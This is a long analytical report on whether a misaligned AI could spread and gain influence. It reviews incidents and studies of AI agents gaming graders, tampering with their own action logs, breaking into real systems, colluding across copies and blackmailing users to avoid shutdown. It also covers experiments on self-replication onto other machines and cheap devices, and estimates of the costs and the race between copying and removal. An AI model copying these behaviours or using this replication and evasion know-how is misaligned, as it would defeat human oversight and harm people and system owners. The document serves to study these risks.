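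OpenAI's agents had also been leaving messages on public websites. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages they left on a German wiki over six weeks, under 3,700 names they had chosen for themselves. Outside researchers made this public in September. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI then called it an instance of misalignment but didn't say when it had learned of the messages.

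In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In each run, a single Claude worked alone, and Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task.

A case outside that assessment comes closer to the influence scenario. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the UK AI Security Institute announced in August that, during a security test, Claude Mythos 5 had pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Instances of the model coordinated across separate test runs and used accounts that other agents had created. The model tried to influence a real person with help from its own copies, though apparently in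 pursuit of the exercise's goal.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude's behaviour on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form and got round limits on data and web access. Anthropic says the effects were minimal and considers these cases much less serious than the earlier ones. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes the oddest example. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, leaving the name and contact fields blank and claiming to recall someone in the area who matched the description.

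### Overdoing a task or forming independent aims

Ortutay (2026) gives the sceptics' explanation in an Associated Press report, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, says "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do" and that they communicated because training had rewarded them for it. He also calls the security of the test environments extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, sees the Hugging Face break-in as a result of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

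Much of the evidence fits this. The agents were trying to score well on tests, and the messages on public sites were about test answers. Fortune (2026) later reported more than 100 messages about a single exercise on cancer statistics in Iowa. The software developer Simon Willison infers from the wiki messages that the tasks had a time limit, which would explain why agents left each other help. OpenAI partly agrees with Misra about the cause. It believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents legitimately work in teams.

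Training can produce misaligned aims even when it works as designed, so "exactly what they were trained to do" is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training then reinforced them. Nobody at OpenAI intended to teach a model to break into another company, even if the rewards encouraged it.

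OpenAI describes how some of the agents also lost sight of their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One noted in its reasoning that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts much the same behaviour, which here required only a persistent drive to pass a test.

A model that learns to cheat on narrow tasks may also start to misbehave more broadly. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, or scoring well through unintended shortcuts. A model trained on real coding exercises began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do so. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models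 sabotaging code, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. Coaching a whistleblower, at least, doesn't look much like trying too hard to finish a job. In the group's earlier scenarios, some models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown. But these were experiments, and a model's choice in a dramatic invented crisis isn't good evidence of what it pursues from week to week.

Anderson expects groups of rogue agents to become more ambitious, because agents with large goals are more likely to get stuck alone and look for help, and have more reason to recruit others. Anderson also argues that groups that survive attempts to remove them will tend to be the persistent ones. This is plausible, but as Anderson acknowledges, the only large example gives it mixed support. The agents did look for each other after getting stuck, but over several days with access to another company's servers, their goal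 was still to get the answers to a test.

That is the main reason to prefer the explanation that the agents were overdoing a task. Nothing in the July records suggests an attempt to win public support or gain power for its own sake. The incidents show that aims nobody intended can arise during a job, spread between agents and lead to serious harm. But the influence scenario requires an aim that outlasts the job, and none has been seen in the incidents so far.

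### What would tell the two apart

An agent's own explanation isn't enough to establish what it believed. In July, Anthropic relied on Claude's written reasoning when it reported that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that basis. Fresh instances of Mythos 5 that looked at individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the rest of the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been while it had an exercise to finish.

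A better method is to return to a point in the record, change one fact and run the model again. When Anthropic added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5's behaviour changed less. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The same method could help to distinguish an agent that is overdoing its task from one with independent aims. Researchers could tell an agent halfway through that it has already passed, or offer it an honest way to give up. If it was only overdoing the task, the misbehaviour should mostly stop. The task would no longer explain its behaviour if it kept gathering access and recruiting helpers after its score was safe.

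The Hugging Face agents never quite faced that test. Most carried on for days after finding the right answer, but they wrongly believed it wasn't enough. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automated grader rather than humans. An agent with long-term plans would have more reason to worry about humans, since they can retrain it or switch it off.

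Self-sacrifice is harder to interpret. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do this. It might care about the group, or it might be following another agent's instructions, as its teamwork training had taught it to. Comparing models with and without that training would help show which explanation is right. Anderson would be less worried if teamwork training explained most of the behaviour than if the models had worked out for themselves that allies are useful.

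The strongest evidence that a model has an aim of its own would be the same hidden goal appearing in unrelated jobs. For example, a model might leave the same kind of help for its successors when writing software, answering customers and summarising reports, and accept worse results in all three to do so. No single assignment could explain that. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for signs of unintended internet access and found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew about, but that search wasn't designed to find a shared goal.

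### Copies that fight and copies that help

If a lasting aim did appear, an AI spread over many machines would still need its copies to cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test in which copies worked against each other. The researchers asked three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers left the instances to work on their own for four hours, and ran 120 such episodes for each model they tested.

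Each instance quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The instances locked each other out of accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own code as somebody else's. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended either without a settlement or with one instance winning by force.

Newer models behaved differently. With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce, although in some of them one instance had first locked the others out. In several episodes the instances agreed to hold a contest over which language performed best. The one working in Rust thought about how to propose measures that would look neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. Counting on copies to keep each other in check would therefore be unwise, because the more capable ones resolved their conflicting orders among themselves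 at the expense of some of their users.

Agents with rival instructions don't always fight. In a pricing game in the same study, three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny.

On the German wiki, agents that were supposed to be working separately exchanged thousands of messages, many of them offering help. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the agents trading answers on a timed test. The difference from the programming experiment probably lies in the tasks, since only one language could win in that experiment, whereas an agent loses nothing by sharing the answer to a statistics question.

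The Hugging Face agents fell in between. They had many different tasks but faced the same obstacle, the grader. They divided up the work, and one agent near the end of its allowance handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left. A few coordinators gave out assignments, and recruiters pressed agents with little time left to take on risky experiments. But agents also ignored requests to pause and got in the way of each other's work. Some impersonated others until the group invented a way to sign messages. About 5% of the agents were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest came from a different, unreleased model. Cooperation therefore didn't require identical weights, and in the programming experiment identical weights hadn't been enough to produce it.

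### Why identical weights can have different aims

Roughly speaking, what a model does depends on two things:

action = f(w, c)

Here w stands for the weights and c for the context, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far, any stored notes and messages from other agents. Copies have the same w, but they have the same c at most at the moment of copying. All the copies will therefore have any aim that training has built into the weights and that appears in every context, while an aim that comes from the instructions will be present only in the copies that receive them. In the programming experiment, nothing in the weights favoured Rust over the other languages, so each instance favoured the language named in its instructions.

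Copies can clash even when their aims are worded identically. If each copy wants "my task" to succeed, each wants a different thing, and if each wants to keep running, they may compete for a limited number of chips. Copies are natural allies only if their aim is about the world and doesn't depend on which copy has it, such as wanting there to be more paperclips. Even then, copies with different memories may disagree about the best way to get more paperclips, and may be unable to tell a real ally's message from a forgery.

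Copies behave very much alike when their contexts are similar. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their project. Acting alike doesn't always help them. In a repeated game in which they would have gained by cooperating, all the agents adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time. Copies can also be poor at pooling what they know. When the researchers split the relevant facts of a decision among four agents, groups of Mythos 5 picked the right option about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models managed 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

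For a secret campaign, the most useful thing about similar copies may be that they all keep quiet. Anderson, writing in late August, knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the attack on Hugging Face. If each of the 1,200 agents on the board had independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the probability that none would do so is

0.99¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about six in a million. At one chance in a thousand each, it would be about 30%. So if the silence was real, either the agents were extremely unlikely to report or their decisions weren't independent. Anderson suggests one reason for the silence. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those likeliest to object may never have seen it. A months-long campaign involving every copy of a model wouldn't have that advantage.

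### One mind or a crowd

In the book's version of the Sable story, Sable is close to a single mind, while in the video it is a crowd of separate copies. The passages that AI in Context quotes compare the book's Sable to "200,000 brains sharing memories and what they learn". It also has a long-term memory. Each part can use what the others discover, so the question of whether they will cooperate hardly comes up.

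This makes the video's account of the technology more realistic, but the copies' loyalty then needs more explanation. Some of Galvanic's customers presumably compete with each other, so separate copies would follow rival instructions and read different documents. They could join one conspiracy only if the hidden aim were in the weights and strong enough to override each customer's instructions. Neither the programming experiment nor the July attack shows a model with an aim like that. In the book, Sable doesn't rely on related models being loyal by default. It breaks into Galvanic to replace the weights of a smaller model based on it with ones it prefers, and it limits its specialised versions so that they follow orders.

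Calling a group of copies "one agent" is reasonable to the extent that they pursue the same end, share what they learn and stick to a common plan. The Hugging Face agents did all of this some of the time. OpenAI says the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence", and it may have been more like a hastily formed company than a mind. Like a company, it could outlast its members. When an agent stopped running, its notes stayed on the board, and new agents took up projects they would never have thought of by themselves. A group could in principle pursue an aim for months this way, even if no copy remembered it for more than a few days.

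An aim stored in shared notes is easier to remove than one in the weights, because people can delete the notes. OpenAI accidentally deleted such notes in early July, when it rebuilt the system that housed an earlier message board without realising what the board was for. By 8 July, agents had started a new one. The agent that set up the main board had no information about any earlier one. It had an impossible task, found that other agents were working nearby, and left a message asking for help.

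## Copying onto other machines and finding computing power

Agents can use a message board to continue a project after the agents that started it have stopped, but only while someone's computers are still running the model. If those computers belong to the developer, the developer can switch them off. To keep running after that, an AI needs a working copy on someone else's machines.

### What a working copy needs

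A copy needs the model's weights and software to run them. One program loads the weights and produces text. Another, called a harness, lets the model run commands, keep notes and continue a task without a person typing each request. The copy also needs hardware with enough memory to hold the weights while it works, which for most capable models means the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. It can keep running there only while someone pays for the machine or fails to notice what the copy is doing.

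Moving the weights is the simplest part. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a model with 122 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Its weights fill about 119 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in 16 minutes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, mentions estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some of the largest models. At the same rate of about one byte per parameter, 5 trillion parameters would fill 5 terabytes and take 11 hours to transfer on the same connection, which wouldn't stop a system that could wait that long.

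Running such a model is harder. Each of the data-centre GPUs in the experiment had 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding 5 terabytes would take 63 of them. Air and colleagues put the rent for two Nvidia H100 GPUs at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, 63 would cost roughly $4,000 to $6,000 a day.

To copy itself to another machine, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights from its developer. The developer sells access to the model over the internet but doesn't release the weights, so an instance working for a customer has no file to send. Theft isn't necessary for models whose weights anyone can download.

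### From separate tasks to a complete copy

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, released in April 2025, was an early attempt to measure how well an AI could replicate across the internet. The AI would need to obtain its weights, get itself running on new machines, find money or computing power, and keep its access while avoiding human control. The benchmark tests these abilities with 20 groups of tasks, which range from opening an account with a cloud provider to getting weights past security measures of varying strength.

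The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. This sounds higher than it is, because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a 7% chance on each is enough:

1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

Generous scoring makes sense in a safety test because a real AI might also get many tries. But outside a test, some failures would alert people, and the AI might then not get another try.

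Models did well at using cloud providers' websites and making cryptocurrency payments, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at a simulated bank-style identity check, and struggled to set up an agent that would keep running or to get model weights past realistic defences. Some failures may not reflect a lack of ability, because models sometimes refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or reported finishing tasks they had not started.

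The institute cautioned that a model that can't do the parts probably can't replicate itself, but that passing every part doesn't prove it can put them together. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues concluded in the accompanying paper that the models did not then pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. According to Air and colleagues, the institute's measure of this ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though none of the models it evaluated tried to replicate spontaneously.

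In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together. They told a model to break into another machine, copy a complete AI system onto it and start the copy. They counted an attempt as successful if the copy answered a query. The counts below exclude runs in which the model refused.

| Model giving the orders | Runs | Full control of target | Weights copied | Model software started | Copy answers |
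|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 16 |

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 attempts, or 81%. With so few runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. Counting refusals as failures lowers Opus 4.6's rate to 72% and GPT-5.4's to 15%, because GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

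The three Claude models, released within about nine months of each other, differed in how far they got. All of them took over the target nearly every time. Opus 4, a leading model in mid-2025, then usually failed to move the weights. Opus 4.5 usually moved them and started the software, but in 20 of 26 cases the copy never answered. By early 2026, the third model usually completed the whole sequence.

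### Easy targets and borrowed weights

The targets were deliberately weak. Each had a single, fairly simple flaw and none of the defences that a real company would normally add. The login details for the whole machine were also stored where an intruder could find them, which real web applications rarely allow. Air and colleagues told the agent which machine to attack, so they didn't test whether it could find reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs. They think finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

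The 81% figure also measures something a little different from self-replication, because Claude had no access to its own weights and instead installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from another company. In the earlier formula, action = f(w, c), the copy had Claude's instructions but not Claude's w. If Opus 4.6 had a hidden aim in its weights, that aim would not have been copied. An AI seeking influence would gain little from spreading another company's model unless it could trust that model to follow its orders.

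The Qwen models did copy themselves. In one demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, the copy there copied itself to Finland, and that one reached India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the start. More systematic tests with Qwen3.5-122B show how fragile such chains are. It succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, each time starting from a copy that already worked. With one attempt per step, the chance of completing all three is

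0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. An agent that could retry without anyone noticing would do much better, so its chances depend heavily on how closely people are watching.

Outside experts found the mechanism familiar. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, AI consultant Jeff Watkins said the agent had carried out fairly standard steps in a computer break-in. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, of HIM Business School, called it "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer). Watkins also thinks that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a model as large as Mythos couldn't copy itself at present because of the resources it needs.

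Sceptics also point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that big model files and busy GPUs are routine in organisations that work with AI. This reply is strongest for places with suitable hardware. A file that size would stand out in an ordinary office, but the office probably couldn't run the model anyway.

A replicator doesn't need a GPU in every machine. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype worm from researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and two other institutions that uses AI to work out how to enter each new machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested the prototype on an invented company's simulated network of 33 machines, only five of which counted as having GPUs. The worm's software could run on the other 28 and send queries to a model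 elsewhere.

In the main tests, the researchers supplied the worm with a pool of GPUs, so those tests measured how well it spread, not whether it could find its own computing power. In a separate test on machines with real GPUs, the worm set up a new working model and a copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that the spreading times in the main tests may be too short, since an attacker starting with a single suitable machine might have to wait for that machine.

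### Fifteen television boxes

The owner of a data centre can cut its power, but household gadgets belong to millions of people who rarely check what the gadgets are doing. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* reported experiments at Anthropic on whether a self-replicating AI could run on such gadgets.

They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each. No single box could hold Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, so each ran a small piece of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, a token being a word or part of one. A reply of 300 tokens, or roughly 225 English words, would take

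300 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 769 seconds

or about 13 minutes, without counting the time to read the other person's message. Few people would form an attachment to a companion that slow. It would matter less for comments on a forum, where a reply after a quarter of an hour looks normal.

Smaller models are faster but less reliable. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tested a model with one billion parameters on a cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, so a 300-token reply took 23 seconds. It also tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of three devices. A version four times as large needed more memory than the computer had available. The test covered only six prompts in one evening, but it shows the choice facing any AI running on cheap devices, between a fast but less capable model and a slower, more capable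 one.

Even a very large number of hijacked devices would provide only modest computing power. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the researchers considered a real network of hijacked devices that had passed two million at its peak. In groups of 15, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The article gives their combined output as 80,000 tokens a second, though 133,000 groups at 0.39 tokens a second each would produce only about 52,000. It compares the higher figure to the output of 40 H100 chips, which would rent for $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. An AI with a few thousand dollars a day could therefore rent the same computing power without hijacking any devices. The hijacked devices would be useful mainly because they have no central off switch.

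The researchers tested spreading separately, on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. They told an AI on one machine to find the others, copy itself over and get a model running on each. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Five trials are too few for a precise rate, and a true rate of 40% could produce this result. No other open model tested completed all the steps, though Zhou and Freeman report that stronger models than GLM-5.2 could also do it.

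Small models could already do many of the individual steps. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware, including types on which an ordinary worm with fixed instructions would fail. When small models left advice for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A group of copies could therefore improve without any change to their weights.

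### What the critics object to

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed Anthropic's claim in a post that Nolan quotes. The target devices required no password, the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, and the programs had explicit instructions to spread. Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still failed to show what its headline suggested.

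The complaint about passwords is fair, and Zhou and Freeman largely concede it. Saxton reports that they call the results an upper bound and write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They left out the break-in because other tests already measure it. This is a sensible way to study one step, but success at two steps in separate experiments doesn't show that a system can do both in a row on the same machine. RepliBench had the same limitation.

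The complaint about instructions is weaker, because Zhou and Freeman were testing capability, not propensity.

Another problem is that GLM-5.2, which gave the orders, needed a much larger computer than the devices it was spreading to. On each device it installed an 8-billion-parameter model rather than a copy of itself. *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026), a news digest, lists GLM-5.2 at 753 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill more than 370 gigabytes, which is more memory than 90 of the TV boxes have combined. If someone shut down the computer running GLM-5.2, the smaller models would have to continue alone, and small models couldn't yet complete the whole process.

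Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close. If models with up to 30 billion parameters keep improving at their past rate, they should match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. In early December, that date was still a few weeks away. A fair way to check the forecast would be to run the eight-device test on the newest small models, then repeat it with passwords switched on.

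Palisade's results from May give some support to the forecast. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in 25 attempts, but its successor with the same number of parameters did so in 4 of 31. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its attempts, and it was copying itself. It had a data-centre GPU and a target the researchers had named, so this doesn't settle what would happen on a network of TV boxes. But a model with under 30 billion parameters had already completed one version of the full process.

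Even if the forecast is right, a model that can spread across cheap devices may be poor at everything else the influence scenario requires. The copies would have to hold conversations, remember people and stick to a plan for months, while taking 13 minutes to produce each reply.

### Paying the rent and avoiding shutdown

In 2024 METR described what it called the rogue replication threat model. According to Air and colleagues' summary, METR treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a threat in their own right. This adds two requirements to the copying tests, because a working copy must also keep paying for its computer and avoid attracting anyone who could turn it off.

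Air and colleagues estimate that the single GPU needed to run Qwen3.6-27B, a small model, costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,400 a month. A person could earn that from part-time freelance work, and an AI might too, though a model this small is less likely to outwit people than a larger one. The 5-trillion-parameter model described earlier would cost well over $100,000 a month to run. An AI of that size could earn more, but it would also have to move larger sums, which attract more attention.

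Some evidence suggests that agents can get money, but little of it is reliable. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay from March 2026, reports that people had set agents to work on prediction markets, gig jobs, new cryptocurrencies and ordinary job applications. Many attempts fail and some succeed, but the essay warns that results are very hard to separate from hype, since people can also make money by selling guides to making money with agents. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which scientists linked to Alibaba said that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

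An AI that steals computing power avoids paying rent, but the machine's owner may notice that it is slow or that the electricity bill is large. If the AI rents computing power instead, the provider or the payment company can close its account. It can reduce its dependence on any one owner, provider or payment company by spreading its copies across several. Air and colleagues stress that once replication is under way, people must disable every copy to shut the AI down.

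AI companies have nonetheless given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once listed it as an ability that would trigger stricter safeguards. The 2024 version made it only a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the policy's thresholds, according to Air and colleagues. OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks before a release to a research category.

There is a reasonable case for treating self-replication as a lower priority. Copying does little damage by itself, and an AI that could break into well-defended machines would already set off alarms about its hacking ability. Watkins also considers self-replication less urgent for now than ransomware and stolen passwords. The case against is that a developer who discovers that a model is harmful can correct the mistake if the model runs in one place, but there may be nobody who can once it has spread.

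An unauthorised copy might also stay on its developer's computers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk of rogue deployments inside AI companies, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. Such a company already has the weights, software and GPUs in place, and it pays for the computing. A copy there would have to avoid being noticed by its developer, but it could skip nearly everything that Palisade and Anthropic measured.

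### Growth against removal

People remove copies while the copies are spreading, so an AI that can replicate may still die out. Suppose a population would double every D days if nobody interfered, and that defenders would remove half of it every H days if it stopped copying. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/D − t/H)

The population grows only if D is smaller than H, meaning that copying outpaces removal.

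As an invented example, let D be 4 and H be 3. Since 1/4 − 1/3 = −1/12, the population halves every 12 days, and a thousand copies would shrink to about 30 in two months and to a single copy in four months. If the AI copied itself at the same rate but the defenders took twice as long, H would be 6. Since 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12, the population would then double every 12 days, and a thousand copies would become about a million in four months.

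There are few real figures for H. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double. Air and colleagues cite a report that puts the median time for a company to detect an intruder at 10 days, and home users may take much longer to suspect that a television has been compromised. On those numbers, the copies would multiply faster than people detected them, at least early on.

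But the formula assumes that there are always new machines to infect. In Palisade's tests, one copy took 30 to 60 minutes. If every copy made another each hour for 10 days, the population would double 240 times and reach about 10⁷², an impossible number. The copies would run out of vulnerable computers with suitable GPUs within the first day or so. For large models on good hardware, the supply of such machines therefore matters much more than the speed of copying. As the supply runs out, D rises, and each security update that closes a common flaw removes machines the copies could have infected as well as ones they already occupy.

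Some copies will be harder to find than others. Defenders will usually catch the most conspicuous ones first, so the remaining population will be harder to remove than the original. If defenders stop early because few copies seem to be left, the population could recover. Something similar has happened with ordinary malware. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes how agencies from eight countries seized the servers behind a program called Emotet in 2021, only for it to be spreading again within a year. However, Emotet had human operators who wanted it back, and an AI that everyone was trying to remove would not.

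An AI that wanted influence might avoid this contest, because rapid spread makes detection more likely and a few hundred quiet copies could run a great many personas. To keep that population steady, it would only need to replace copies as fast as it lost them, which in the formula means D equals H. If defenders find almost nothing, H is very long and the copies hardly need to replicate.

### Replicators made of text

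*Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that, unlike the systems discussed so far, can copy themselves without copying a model. Its main example is OpenClaw, a program that turns a language model into an agent that can work for long periods. Each OpenClaw agent is distinguished from the others by a few text files, typically about 50 kilobytes in all, that describe its character, instructions and memories. The rest of the software is free to download, and the agent uses a model run by another company.

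Such an agent can replicate by copying its files to another server and starting the software there. The essay imagines a user who asks an agent to copy itself and then goes to bed. By morning there are two agents with the same personality and much the same goals. Nobody would worry about that case, but it would be worrying if nobody were in charge of the copy, or if the copy started running scams to pay for its server.

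By the essay's estimate, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, while an agent's files, even with a long history, take up perhaps a megabyte. That is a millionth of the size, and sending it takes about a second. The agent also doesn't need a GPU and can run on a free or very cheap server. The essay's author later acknowledged that RepliBench had already included this kind of replication in 2025.

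These agents copy their files (c) and rent the model weights (w). This helps them survive because they can switch when a better or cheaper model appears, but it also makes survival harder because their behavior then depends on the new model's training as well as on their files. A stricter model might refuse to adopt a personality written for a compliant one. An aim that training had built into the old model's weights wouldn't carry over unless that model had written it into the files.

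*persona self replication experiment*, a follow-up, reports that a persona which had emerged in one model could move to others "with decent fidelity". The procedure involved retraining the new model's weights with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, not just copying text. Companies that sell access to closed models don't let outside agents rewrite the models' weights, so this method mostly requires open models and brings back some of the hardware costs that copying text files avoids.

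According to the essay, evolution would also play a part. An agent can add to its own files, so copies will differ, and those that happen to spread better will become more common. This can happen without a plan or a misaligned aim at the start, just as a chain letter can spread whether or not its text is sincere. Selection favours copies that spread, whether or not they stay loyal to a shared goal, so after many rounds of change they might compete for the same money and servers. An AI that released such agents to serve its own ends could easily lose control of them.

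According to the essay, the likely harm is scams, spam, manipulative content and wasted computing power, which is closer to the harm from computer viruses than to a takeover. The essay describes true replication of the weights as far more serious, but predicts that the lesser danger will arrive sooner because today's models already have the necessary technical skills.

These agents depend on other people at several points. Hosting companies can close their servers, and payment firms can cut off their money, although cryptocurrency makes that harder. Flaws in the agents' shared software may let defenders disable many of them at once. The company that supplies the model has the most direct control, because it receives every request the agent makes. If it recognises the pattern and stops answering, the agent keeps its files but can't use them until it finds another supplier. In early 2026, few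 models could sustain a long-running agent, so there were few suppliers. Each capable model with downloadable weights weakens that control, because many companies can offer it and an agent with enough money could rent hardware and run it itself.

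## Many accounts and fake personas on social media

A few hundred copies of a misaligned AGI, running secretly on other people's computers, could write for thousands of personas. Those personas would have influence only if people came across them, believed them and kept listening. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from campaigns in which humans directed an AI, so it shows what an AI can do but not how likely one is to do it on its own initiative.

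### What a crowd adds to a single voice

One popular account can reach millions of people, but it can't look like a crowd. Readers reasonably treat agreement among strangers as evidence, provided the strangers made up their minds separately. As an invented example, suppose a reader thinks a rumour is as likely to be true as false, and that any given commenter is 1.5 times as likely to support it if it is true. Ten independent supporters should then move the odds to

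1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

to one, or about 98%. If one operator wrote all ten comments, they are worth no more than a single comment, and the odds should be 1.5 to one, or 60%. The reader sees the same ten comments either way.

This false agreement is the central concern of *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* by Schroeder, Cha, Bostrom and colleagues (2025), published in *Science* in 2026. They argue that people are influenced more by what their peers seem to think than by evidence. AI accounts could plant the same view in groups that rarely agree with each other, so that it appears to have support on all sides.

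Separate personas also let an AI join groups where a single persona would look out of place. The same account can't convincingly be a nurse in one group and a farmer in another, or a loyal member of two opposed parties. An AI with no stake in the parties' dispute could join both through separate accounts.

Having many accounts also gives the AI some protection against removal. If a platform closes half of a hundred accounts, fifty are left. This helps most when the accounts are interchangeable, such as those that only click "like". If the platform closes a persona that somebody has confided in for a year, the AI would have to start that friendship again with a new one. The platform may also close all the accounts at once if an investigator finds that they have a common owner.

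### A face and a voice

A text-only persona is hard to maintain when someone asks to talk. Deepfakes give it a face and a voice, which helped scammers defraud the British engineering firm Arup in early 2024. A finance worker in its Hong Kong office received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer. The worker suspected a scam until a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. The worker then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million.

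The call used deepfakes of several familiar people, who all vouched for the same request. The worker already trusted the people the criminals had copied, whereas an invented persona must earn that trust. However, no real person can expose an invented persona by denying having been on the call. The fraud also had to stay consistent only briefly, while a companion who talks to someone every week for a year has to remember what it said and look the same each time.

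Live video also needs a lot of computing power. The network of 15 television boxes that Anthropic tested took about 13 minutes to write one text reply, so an AI running on hijacked devices would have to rent better hardware before it could join a video call.

### Forecasts and data about swarms

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

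Much of what the paper describes is a forecast. Swarms could map social networks and find receptive communities, run millions of small experiments on wording, and stay in a community long enough to change its language and identity. The paper calls the harms to democracy "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts and earn money.

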